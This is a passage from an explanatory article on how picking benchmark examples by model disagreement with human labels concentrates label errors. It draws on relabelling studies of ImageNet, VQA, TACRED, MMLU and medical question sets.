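where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two 20% models and a correlation of 0.5, both reject 12% of right labels instead of 4%. If their rejections of wrong labels are equally correlated, the share of wrong labels among the examples that both models fail is 27%, much closer to 19% than to 52%.

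Individual accuracy is a poor guide to this overlap. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The models err together on 0.5% of examples if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the better model errs only where the other does. In the pool above, the share of wrong labels would be about 90% in the first case and 49% in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all of them fail at once. For example, three models with 20% error rates and no correlation between any pair could all fail together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of the correctly labelled examples. If they keep 365 wrong labels, as in the table, wrong labels could make up anywhere from 49% to 100% of the examples kept. To find the actual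 share, a builder has to check a sample of labels carefully and count how often all the models reject a correct one.

Chen also describes a simple "common-shock" model in which all the models fail on certain examples and their errors on the rest are independent. Suppose 5% of the correctly labelled examples are of this kind. Five models with 20% error rates then all fail on about 5% of correctly labelled examples, instead of the 0.03% expected if all errors were independent, and wrong labels make up 38% of the kept examples instead of 99%. Adding more models can't bring the joint failure rate below 5%.

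Those 5% are the hard examples the builder wants. Selecting examples where every model disagrees with the label only makes sense if models share mistakes, because otherwise nearly all of those examples are mislabelled.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem earlier in software that runs several independently written versions of a program as a safeguard. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such versions fail together more often than independence would predict. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. If a randomly chosen model has probability d of failing on an example, two models chosen this way both fail on it with probability d². Averaged over the pool, this equals the square of the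 mean of d plus the variance of d, so for the same average error rate, more variation in difficulty means more joint failures. For example, if two models each fail on 40% of one half of the examples and never on the other half, each has an error rate of 20%, but they fail together 8% of the time rather than 4%.

The software researchers also found that using different development methods made simultaneous failures less likely. Having fewer shared failures is a drawback when selecting examples where every model disagrees with the human label. A more varied panel of models shares fewer mistakes on correctly labelled examples, so a larger share of the selected examples will have wrong labels.

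Models can also share habits that lead them to the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gave four models from different families 198 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On six questions, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In one case they all reported an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol, while the recorded answer was the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. In another they all linked an absorption line to hydrogen's well-known 21 cm line, but the recorded answer was the cold gas between the stars. On two of the six, the models had given the recorded answer in a different format, and the grader had wrongly marked it as incorrect. Selecting the questions that all four models failed would have kept these two along with the four real errors.

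Measurements confirm that language models often err on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models all missed 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models. Strong models each reject few right labels, but they tend to reject the same ones, which partly offsets the benefit of using better models.

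### What wrong labels do to scores

A model that answers every question correctly would score only 51% on a test made from the 5% model's 925 disputes, because 450 of the recorded answers are wrong. In general, such a model scores one minus the share of wrong labels. Someone who saw the best models level off at 51% might wrongly conclude that half the test was still unsolved. The selecting model scores zero because the builder kept only questions where the model's answer differed from the recorded one.

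A model can exceed this ceiling only by giving wrong answers that match wrong labels. Suppose a second model answers 80% of the correctly labelled questions correctly and repeats half of the wrong labels, perhaps because it learned from the same annotators. It would score 65% and rank above the perfect model. Wrong labels also make real differences between models look smaller. Two models that answer 60% and 80% of the correctly labelled questions correctly, and never repeat a wrong label, would score 31% and 41%.

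Guo's experiments show a similar effect. 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 ImageNet images where at least 50 of 66 other classifiers disagreed with the label. This made the test look very hard, but about 48% of the 36 models' errors were on images with wrong labels. The same models averaged 44% on 444 of the images for which two independent relabellings confirmed the label and found no other labelled object.

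Wrong labels explain only part of that increase. Errors on mislabelled images make up about 37% of all answers, so leaving them out would raise the average to 35% at most. The rest of the increase must come from the other requirements for the 444, such as excluding images that show several objects. Still, a builder who used the 22% to measure difficulty would have greatly overestimated it.

### Where people make mistakes

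So far, the calculations have assumed that every human label has the same chance of being wrong, which researchers call constant-rate noise or random classification noise. Massart noise is a more general model that lets this chance depend on the example. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) defines it for two labels, where example x gets a wrong label with probability η(x), which never exceeds some limit η below one half. Constant-rate noise is the special case in which η(x) is the same for every example. The average error rate can be far below the limit, so a pool with few wrong labels overall can still contain examples on which people are nearly guessing.

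As long as the chance of a wrong label is below one half for every example, the majority label from enough independent annotators will be right. But if most people misunderstand an example, adding more votes only makes the wrong label look more certain.

*Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) argues that Massart noise is the more realistic description because labelling errors can come from difficulty and ambiguity as well as chance. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of error: the example itself, the annotator's lasting traits, such as a lack of expertise, and the situation, such as tiredness. They found evidence of all three in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Tiredness can cause errors on any example, so it resembles constant-rate noise. But even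 careful annotators make more errors on blurred pictures, sentences with two readings and long technical documents. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) cites earlier annotation studies that also found that people regularly make errors on hard cases.

This raises e in the part of the pool that supplies the hard examples. We can divide the 10,000 examples into 8,000 easy and 2,000 difficult ones, each with two possible labels. The model errs on 1% of the easy examples and 21% of the difficult ones, or 5% overall. The annotators also err on 5% overall, either at the same rate in both groups or at the model's rate in each. Within each group, the annotators' errors are independent of the model's.

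| Examples | Annotators' error rate, constant | Share of disputes with a wrong label | Annotators' error rate, rising with difficulty | Share of disputes with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 84% | 1% | 50% |
| Difficult | 5% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| All | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

The overall share of wrong labels is the same in both cases, because the annotators now make their mistakes where the model is less likely to catch them. But the share among the difficult examples triples. Under constant-rate noise, a builder could remove most of the wrong labels by discarding disputes that look easy. When errors rise with difficulty, this no longer works, and the remaining wrong labels are on examples that a second annotator is also likely to get wrong.

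However, label noise that rises with difficulty is not always worse for a selection method than constant-rate noise. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random selection in simulations with both kinds of noise. On a breast cancer dataset, noise that rose with difficulty reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than constant-rate noise did at six of eight noise levels. On two other datasets, it did so at none of the eight. These results apply only indirectly to selection by human–model disagreement, because uncertainty sampling chooses examples before they have labels.

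### The assumptions and how they can fail

The formula is exact when e, a and b are known for the pool. A builder usually has to guess them, and a wrong guess can make the estimate too high or too low.

The pool's error rate matters most when the model is good. With the 5% model, wrong labels make up 32% of disputes if the pool contains half as many wrong labels as the builder thought, and 67% if it contains twice as many.

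b is high only if the model has not learned the annotators' mistakes, but the model trained on the RVL-CDIP documents had learned them. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that a person and a model can also misread an example in the same way without such training. Shared mistakes lower the share of wrong labels among the disputed examples, but they leave more wrong labels among the examples where the model and the annotator agree. If b fell below a, the disputed examples would have a smaller share of wrong labels than the whole pool.

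The calculation also assumes that every example has one right label. Suppose that 500 of the 9,500 examples counted as correctly labelled are ambiguous, and that the model disagrees with the human label on half of them. The 5% model then produces 1,150 disputes, of which 450 are wrong labels, 450 are hard examples and 250 are ambiguous examples. The share of wrong labels falls from 49% to 39%, and the share of usable hard examples falls from 51% to 39%. Disputes caused by differing instructions have a similar effect.

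The formula describes the selected examples before anyone checks them. Suppose reviewers check the 925 disputes and remove 80% of the wrong labels, along with 5% of the right ones by mistake. That would leave 90 wrong labels among about 541 examples, or 17%, which is still more than three times the error rate of the original pool.

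## Experiments on data whose labels people have checked again

Researchers can measure error enrichment directly when people have relabelled an entire dataset. They run a failure screen on the old labels, as a builder would, then use the new labels to count how many of the examples it kept had a wrong old label. The new labels also give the error rate of the whole pool for comparison.

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so few researchers have done it. The best-studied case is ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Two teams have relabelled all of it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels, called ReaL, by asking people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed for each photograph. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven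 trained annotators start from scratch and draw boxes around the objects a person would notice at first glance. According to the resulting labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Both versions contain errors, and they disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of photographs. ReImageNet's annotators were not experts on animal species, and they saw model suggestions while they worked, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them. If so, the new labels match model predictions too often, and an experiment based on them will somewhat overstate how many of the original labels that differ from model predictions are wrong.

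### What survives a failure screen

Guo used both versions to test failure screens built from 103 public image classifiers, with ReImageNet as the main answer key. An original label counted as wrong if the annotators found no object of that class in the photograph, so a label that named one of several objects counted as correct. By this definition, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The screens in the table use 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels.

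| Screen | Share of photographs kept | Share of these with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier (ResNet-50) fails | 24% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 15% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest screen kept 1,892 photographs and raised the share of wrong labels by a factor of 5.5. The result depends little on the answer key, since the share is 69% with the ReaL labels. Another 26% of the photographs kept had a correct label but showed several objects, so a model could fail by naming a different one. Only 204 photographs (11%) were the hard examples a builder hopes to find, each showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models recognised.

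Guo's counts can also be used to check the probability argument. All 66 models disagreed with the original label on about 1.6% of the correctly labelled photographs, far more than if their errors were independent. They all disagreed with it on about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs, so a wrongly labelled photograph was roughly 13 times as likely to be selected as a correctly labelled one. For the other 79% of wrongly labelled photographs, at least one model gave the same wrong label as the original annotators.

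More accurate classifiers selected a larger share of wrong labels, as the argument predicts. Among the photographs where a classifier disagreed with the label, the share with a wrong label rose from 18% for AlexNet, the least accurate of the 66 classifiers, to 42% for the most accurate.

A disagreement score would not have helped. Guo ranked the photographs by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the original label, then kept the lowest-ranked ones, as many as the strictest screen had kept. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% were also in the strictest screen's selection.

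An earlier study of the same photographs gave label errors a much smaller role. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models and found that 46.0% of the photographs were "trivial" (practically every model got them right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (practically every model got them wrong). They concluded that label errors amplify this split but do not cause it. Photographs with several objects, no clear main object or an odd presentation were more often impossible, even after the researchers removed known label errors.

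The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The known errors came from an earlier search that found problems in about 6% of the labels, roughly half the share that ReImageNet later found, so some of the remaining "impossible" photographs were probably mislabelled too. The screens also differed in strictness. In Guo's experiment, one screen kept 11% of the photographs, and 42% of those had wrong labels, so most were still labelled correctly.

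Meding and colleagues suggested removing the impossible photographs as well as the trivial ones, because models differ mainly on the photographs in between. Someone building a hard test would do the opposite and keep the impossible ones.

### The curve and its tests

Across 462 screens, the share of wrong labels depended mostly on how many photographs survived. It mattered less whether the screen had become stricter by adding models or by making one model fail on more random crops of the same photograph. If π is the share of wrong labels in the pool and f is the share of photographs that survive, Guo's single fitted formula for the share of wrong labels among the survivors is about

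1.30 × π / f^0.47

If a screen keeps 10% of the ImageNet photographs, about 43% of those kept should therefore have wrong labels, rising to about 59% if it keeps 5%. Halving the number of photographs kept multiplies the share of wrong labels by about 1.39. Separate fits give a factor of 1.34 when the builder adds models and 1.49 when the builder adds crops.

Bayes' rule explains why the share rises, but it doesn't imply this formula, which only summarises the data. With no screen (f = 1), the formula gives 1.3 times the pool's true error rate. When the screen selects fewer than about 1.6% of photographs, the formula gives a share above 100%, so Guo caps it at 100%.

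Guo then fixed the screens and formulas before testing the curve on models not used to fit it. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for 213 screens built from 22 image–text models, which match pictures to written class names, and by the same average for 181 screens built from 14 models with much larger training sets. Assuming that a fixed share of wrong labels always survives gave errors of 6 to 7 points.

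The curve also predicted well how many wrong labels the selection rules of two published tests would collect when Guo re-ran them on ImageNet's photographs. The ImageNet-D rule selects photographs that four models all get wrong. Of these, 41.4% had wrong labels, and the curve predicted 41.5%. The ImageNet-Hard rule selects photographs that one model gets wrong on all 324 zoomed crops. Of these, 53.6% had wrong labels, and the curve predicted 47.3%. All of these checks used the same 50,000 photographs, so they show that the curve carries over to new models but don't show whether it carries over to new data.

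### Where the curve fails

The curve's predictions were less accurate on new data. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 photographs that another team collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, and a separate group has relabelled it. For a mild screen, the curve predicted 27% wrong labels, which matched the measured share. When the screen kept only photographs that all 66 classifiers failed on, the curve predicted 46%, but the measured share was 67%.

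Guo also repeated this test with two AI models judging the labels. This time the prediction was too high instead of too low, at 58% wrong labels for the strictest screen when the result was 53%. The human figures deserve more weight, because the AI judges' results for the mild screen are hard to believe. Their estimate of its share of wrong labels was 5.5%, well below their estimate of 13.1% for the whole set.

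On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the labels conflict with the most common vote of about 50 people. The strictest screens, built from the most accurate models, left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of these were mislabelled. That is roughly 60 times the overall rate, compared with 5.5 times on ImageNet, though the counts are tiny (in one case 7 of 13). The curve was off by 10.1 points on average, mostly because it predicted too few wrong labels. This is likely because these models rarely reject a right label, which is probably also true of strong language models on simple classification tasks.

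The curve's largest error was an overestimate. ImageNet-A's selection rule let a model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes and required it to fail on ten crops with low confidence. When Guo re-ran this rule, it selected 2.3% of the photographs, and 24.1% of those had a wrong label, while the curve predicted 60.4%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the rule selected 6.9%, and 28% of those had a wrong label, close to the prediction. The shorter list had removed many confusions on both correctly and wrongly labelled photographs, so the rule selected fewer photographs without raising the share of wrong labels. Multiple-choice questions also restrict the possible answers, so the share of questions that a screen selects may also be a poor guide to how many of them have a wrong answer key.

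The released version of ImageNet-A seems to have no more wrong labels than ImageNet itself. After the screen, its builders had people pick out clear photographs of single objects. One volunteer, who saw no model answers, judged 200 of the released photographs for Guo. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found that 10% of those had wrong labels. Because the other 60 were undecided, the true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

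### Hard photographs after checking

Removing the wrong labels leaves a small but hard test. The 444 confirmed photographs, on which 36 other models averaged 44% accuracy, came from a screen for photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Guo also built confirmed sets with a looser and a stricter screen. The table gives the average accuracy of the same 36 models on each set. Their average on all 50,000 photographs was 79%.

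| Screen | Photographs kept | Accuracy on these | Confirmed by both relabellings | Accuracy on confirmed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 7,303 | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 5,735 | 22% | 444 | 44% |
| All 66 fail | 1,892 | 7% | 41 | 25% |

On ImageNet-V2, the same procedure raised accuracy from 23% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole set was 72%, so the confirmed photographs are much harder than average. Checking also changed the ranking of the 36 models, with one moving eight places under the middle screen. Some of this change may be noise, because there were only 444 photographs.

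Only 41 of 50,000 photographs passed both the strictest screen and the check, which shows how wasteful the method can be. This count may be too low because ReaL is poorly suited to confirming labels that models don't predict. Its raters judged classes that models had proposed.

Correcting a test's labels can change its scores very little. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, and Guo found that 32% of the images in that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Yet when Guo accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under the new labels, 26% of its errors became correct, but 13% of its correct answers became errors. None of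 the ten best models moved more than two places in the ranking.

The model must have matched many wrong labels in the original scoring. Guo had left out 697 photographs in which ReImageNet's annotators found no object from any of the classes, and the model gave the original label for 50.8% of them. The model may have learned the original annotators' habits from the training data, or the new annotators may have overlooked some objects.

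### Two models as judges of the labels

Neither ImageNet-A nor the other half of ImageNet-Hard has been fully relabelled by people, so Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge samples of their labels. Each judge saw the photograph, the label and a few alternative classes with definitions. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it. In the table, precision is the share of labels rejected by both judges that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that both judges rejected.

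| Photographs | Human reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, selected by failure screens | ReImageNet | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, random | ReImageNet | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | ReImageNet | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | One volunteer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | One volunteer | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The judges compare well with people on the photographs that failure screens had selected. ReaL's human labels, scored against ReImageNet in the same way, had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81, so the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Part of the judges' high precision comes from the selection, because half of the selected photographs had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the random ones.

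On ImageNet-A, the two judges' recall fell sharply, and they caught only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer had rejected. The volunteer also made mistakes, missing 4 of 14 wrong labels on photographs whose correct labels were known. Still, a builder who relied on the two judges would have concluded that about 4% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, while the volunteer's figure was 10%. Judges that do well on one set of images can't be trusted on another until they have been checked against people on that set too.

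### Questions about pictures

The part of Guo's study closest to language models uses VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures with ten human answers each, the most common of which is the official answer. Nobody has relabelled the collection, so Guo counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. Of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. Among questions where one of six vision–language models failed to give the official answer, the share was typically 44%, and among those where all six failed, it was 66%. The ImageNet curve predicted the disputed share for 27 such selections of questions with an average error of 1.6 percentage points.

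A disputed answer is often ambiguous rather than wrong. When one question asked why an animal's stripe looked the way it did, the official answer was "photoshop", which one of the ten people had given, while others said "hybrid", "painted" or "birth defect". A model that gives any of these other answers fails the screen, so the scoring method almost guarantees some of the rise. The measure also can't detect errors on yes/no questions, because one of the two answers will nearly always get at least half the votes. Even among yes/no questions that all six models failed, only 1% had a disputed answer.

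Guo expected disputed answers to be more common in AdVQA too, since people wrote its questions to fool a model and kept those that did. Instead, only 10.5% of its questions had a disputed answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Two or three other people had checked whether each AdVQA question could be answered from the picture, and it was kept only if at least two agreed. After seeing the result, Guo suggested that this check removed the ambiguous questions. AdVQA also has different pictures and newly written questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check. But the result is consistent with ImageNet-A, where people also reviewed the images left after filtering and the share of wrong labels stayed low.

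### Text

The evidence from text is older and less direct. It began when *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite, the filter of simple classifiers that Phang and colleagues later tested, to SNLI. Each sentence pair in SNLI's validation set has five human labels. On the examples the filter kept, the best model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy, calculated from the five labels, fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. People therefore disagreed with the recorded label nearly twice as often on these examples. When the filter used a weaker model, human accuracy fell only to 82.3% with one such model and 80.3% with another.

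Phang and colleagues found the same pattern with their 18 models on SNLI and MNLI. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the five annotators agreed on the examples that remained. The number of remaining examples did not shrink steadily as the models got stronger, so smaller selections can't fully explain the lower agreement. Examples that the filter removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was used.

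These results can't show how many labels were wrong. The recorded label was the one that at least three of the five people chose, so the dataset has no independent answer to compare it with. Phang and colleagues write that the remaining examples could be genuinely difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

AFLite can also remove wrong labels, because its classifiers learn from the labels they are filtering. Le Bras and colleagues planted clues to the label in an artificial dataset and then flipped some of the labels. The filter removed most of the flipped examples, probably because the clues made them easy to predict.

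The closest experiment to Guo's on text is a study of TACRED, a collection of about 106,000 sentences. Each sentence has two marked phrases, and crowd workers chose the relation between them from 42 options, such as "city of birth" or "no relation". In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 models on the development and test sets and selected every sentence where at least half of the models disagreed with the crowd workers' label. They added a control group of sentences where at least 39 models agreed with that label. Trained annotators then relabelled both groups without knowing whether each suggested label came from the crowd workers or the models.

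The annotators changed 49.9% of the labels on the difficult test sentences and 8.9% of those in the control group. On the development set, the figures were 52.1% and 8.1%. The annotators also agreed well with one another on the difficult test sentences (a kappa of 0.85), which suggests that many of the old labels were wrong rather than debatable.

To calculate how much the screen raised the share of wrong labels, we need the error rate of the whole pool. We can't estimate it from the control group, which contains only easy sentences and very few with the label "no relation", which covers about 80% of TACRED. The dataset's builders had checked 300 random sentences and found that 6.7% had wrong labels. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, later had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset and found 23.9% wrong, but they had also changed some definitions, which accounts for part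 of that figure. The screen raised the share of wrong labels by a factor of about two to seven, depending on which rate is right.

The lower and higher pool rates are too far apart to test Guo's curve on text. At least half the models failed on about 12% of the test sentences. For a screen that selects this share, the formula predicts that 23% of the selected labels are wrong with the lower pool rate and 83% with the higher one. The measured share, 50%, lies between the two predictions.

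More recent studies with large language models usually re-examine only the disputed labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had experts judge the examples where a group of models disagreed with the recorded label, and treated all other labels as correct. This method can show whether the recorded label or the models' label was right, but it misses recorded errors that the models also made, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate for the pool.

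*From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models answered incorrectly. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the correct answer in the key is to check the pulse. In a third, a typing error has corrupted the correct option. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are hard and how many have a wrong answer in the key.

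The arithmetic by which selecting on disagreement raises the share of wrong labels applies to text as well as photographs, and the TACRED results point the same way. The size of the effect may differ in text, since the curve already failed to fit other collections of photographs. Guo is preparing a second paper on the labels in text benchmarks.

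## Audits of published test sets

Most people who audit a published test set run strong models on it, list the questions where the models disagree with the answer key, and ask subject experts to work out the answers to only those questions again. This uses a failure screen to find errors in the answer key instead of hard questions.

Such an audit can measure error enrichment only if someone also checks questions that aren't on the list. *BioEVAL* (2026) ran 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions from its bioengineering test, then sent experts the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 answered correctly. The second group shows how often experts object to questions that every model answered correctly. Like the control group in the TACRED study, however, it doesn't represent the whole test.

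### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of MMLU in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already identified 34 of the 69 keys as wrong. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35 and could not settle the last six.

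The key was therefore wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two cases, one had no fully correct option, and in the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key has both falling, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports. If an American household buys the system for $500, consumption and imports both rise by $500. Net exports fall by $500, but the two changes cancel out in GDP, which only counts what the country produces. Subtracting the import without also counting the purchase as consumption gives the key's answer. Anyone can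 check this in an economics textbook, without relying on the models' answers.

Even if all six unsettled keys turn out to be right, the key was wrong in 91% of the questions where all twelve models opposed it. But the screen missed most of the errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and all twelve models opposed only 34 of them (40%).

Requiring all twelve models to disagree with the key is strict, because a question is dropped if even one model gives the key's answer. If each model disagreed with 93% of wrong keys, independently of the others, all twelve would disagree with only about 42% of them. Requiring ten of the twelve would catch more errors, but people would also have to check more correct keys. Some models may also have learned the key's wrong answers, since MMLU and its key are public.

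If the screen found 40% of the unknown errors, as it did of the known ones, the 63 wrong keys it caught imply roughly 158 in all, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number is higher if models and experts tend to notice the same errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, but that figure includes faults other than wrong keys, such as missing context.

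Correcting the 63 keys would raise all twelve models' scores by 1.1 percentage points, so it wouldn't change their ranking. Only wrong keys on which the models split can change the ranking, and a search for questions where all the models agree on an answer other than the key can't find them.

### A model in place of the experts

*From Small to Large* tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions from four tests, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. PubMedQA, which gives the abstract of a medical study and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", supplied 42 of the 107, and careful people could disagree about when a qualified finding still counts as a "yes". One question asks whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. The key's answer is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Another asks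 whether an ultrasound count predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level do. The key's answer is "maybe", and all twelve models answered "yes".

The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, rather than clinicians, audit the answer keys. It also examined the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly. The table shows the flags that remained after a second review.

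| Questions | Number | Flagged | Key wrong | Key outdated | Alternative answer | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude judged 18 of the 107 flagged answer keys (17%) to be plainly wrong. It considered most of the other flagged questions open to more than one answer, which makes them poor test questions but doesn't make their keys wrong.

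These judgements are weaker evidence than the expert checks on MMLU. Claude was trained on much of the same text as the twelve models, so it may well share any misconception they have in common. Claude gave the same answer as the models on 45 of the 94 questions where most models agreed. This could be independent evidence that the key is doubtful on those 45 questions, or it could be a result of the shared training text.

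The 60 control questions can't settle this. They show that Claude doesn't object to keys at random, but all twelve models had agreed with those keys, so a model with the same blind spots would have accepted them too. A more useful control would be hard questions whose keys clinicians had confirmed and most models had rejected. Claude may also have missed errors, since the two model judges in Guo's study missed nearly all the labels that a volunteer rejected on ImageNet-A.

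Removing all 125 flagged questions left the ranking of the twelve models essentially unchanged. Only 60 of them could have affected the ranking, because every model missed the other 65. Those 60 are among the questions that separate the leading models.

### When unanimous models are wrong

Other results make agreement among models look far less trustworthy. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer medical questions eight times each. On MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, all eight answers were the same for 746 questions, and 100 of those (13.4%) were answered wrong. On MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

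Unanimity is weaker evidence here than in the MMLU audit, because all eight answers came from the same model. The percentages also measure different things. Yue and Vance counted how often the answer key was wrong when the models disagreed with it, while Wang and colleagues counted how often the unanimous answer differed from the key, without rechecking the key. Some of the 100 "wrong" answers on MedQA may therefore be right.

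However, wrong answer keys can't explain most of the MedXpertQA result. They would have to be extremely common, and the model's overall accuracy there was close to chance. They can't explain all of the MedQA result either. In *From Small to Large*, the much stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus missed only 68 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. If the two studies used the same questions, as their totals suggest, the stronger model's answers matched the key on at least 32 of the 100.

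Different models can also agree on the same mistake. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used answers from two small open models and GPT-5 nano to examine MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable model answer was the same option, and the answer key listed a different one. The researchers called these questions candidates for review, and no one has rechecked them.

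They also measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option. This happened in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after they shuffled the answers across questions. Agreement between two models is therefore much weaker evidence against the answer key than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

Wrong keys inflate this measurement, though. When two models give the right answer and the key is wrong, the calculation counts their agreement as a shared mistake. The same problem affects any measure of correlated errors that relies on an unchecked key, including Kohli's count of the items that nine models all missed. Researchers would have to correct the key first to measure how often models really share mistakes.

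Degtiarev and colleagues also found that a small processing mistake can hide most disputes. An earlier version of their software filled in some model answers from the answer key. After they fixed the mistake, the number of unanimous disputes was eleven times higher.

### What decides which side is right

As with single models, the answer depends on how often all the models choose the same wrong option when the key is right. Suppose 3% of the keys in a test are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40% of those, roughly as the MMLU audit suggests.

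| Correctly keyed questions on which all models choose the same wrong option | Share of unanimous disputes in which the key is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 5% |

MMLU belongs in the first row of the table. The twelve models unanimously disputed the key on at most six of its more than 5,000 correctly keyed questions. Most MMLU questions are at school or university level, and the models rarely get those wrong. A weak model answering specialist questions belongs near the bottom of the table.

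A model's strength matters only relative to the difficulty of the questions. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers differed from the answer key six times as often on MedXpertQA as on MedQA. An auditor therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on an easy test will hold on a hard one. The difficulty of the questions isn't a reason to trust the key either, since experts also make more errors on hard questions.

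Even strong models can make the same errors, because they all learn from similar text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test of five models on 59 questions about texts whose publishers had later corrected a serious error. The models answered without access to the documents. When a model committed to one of the two versions, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time (57 of 127 answers). On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. In one of these, they said that a certain test of plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, as the EU regulation originally stated. The corrected text makes the test mandatory, so an auditor who trusted the models here would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

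Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The models in an audit should at least answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested agents that consulted one another on 11,094 medical questions. With Qwen3-32B, consultation raised the share of questions answered unanimously from 67.6% to 94.2%, and the share answered unanimously but incorrectly from 14.8% to 27.0%.

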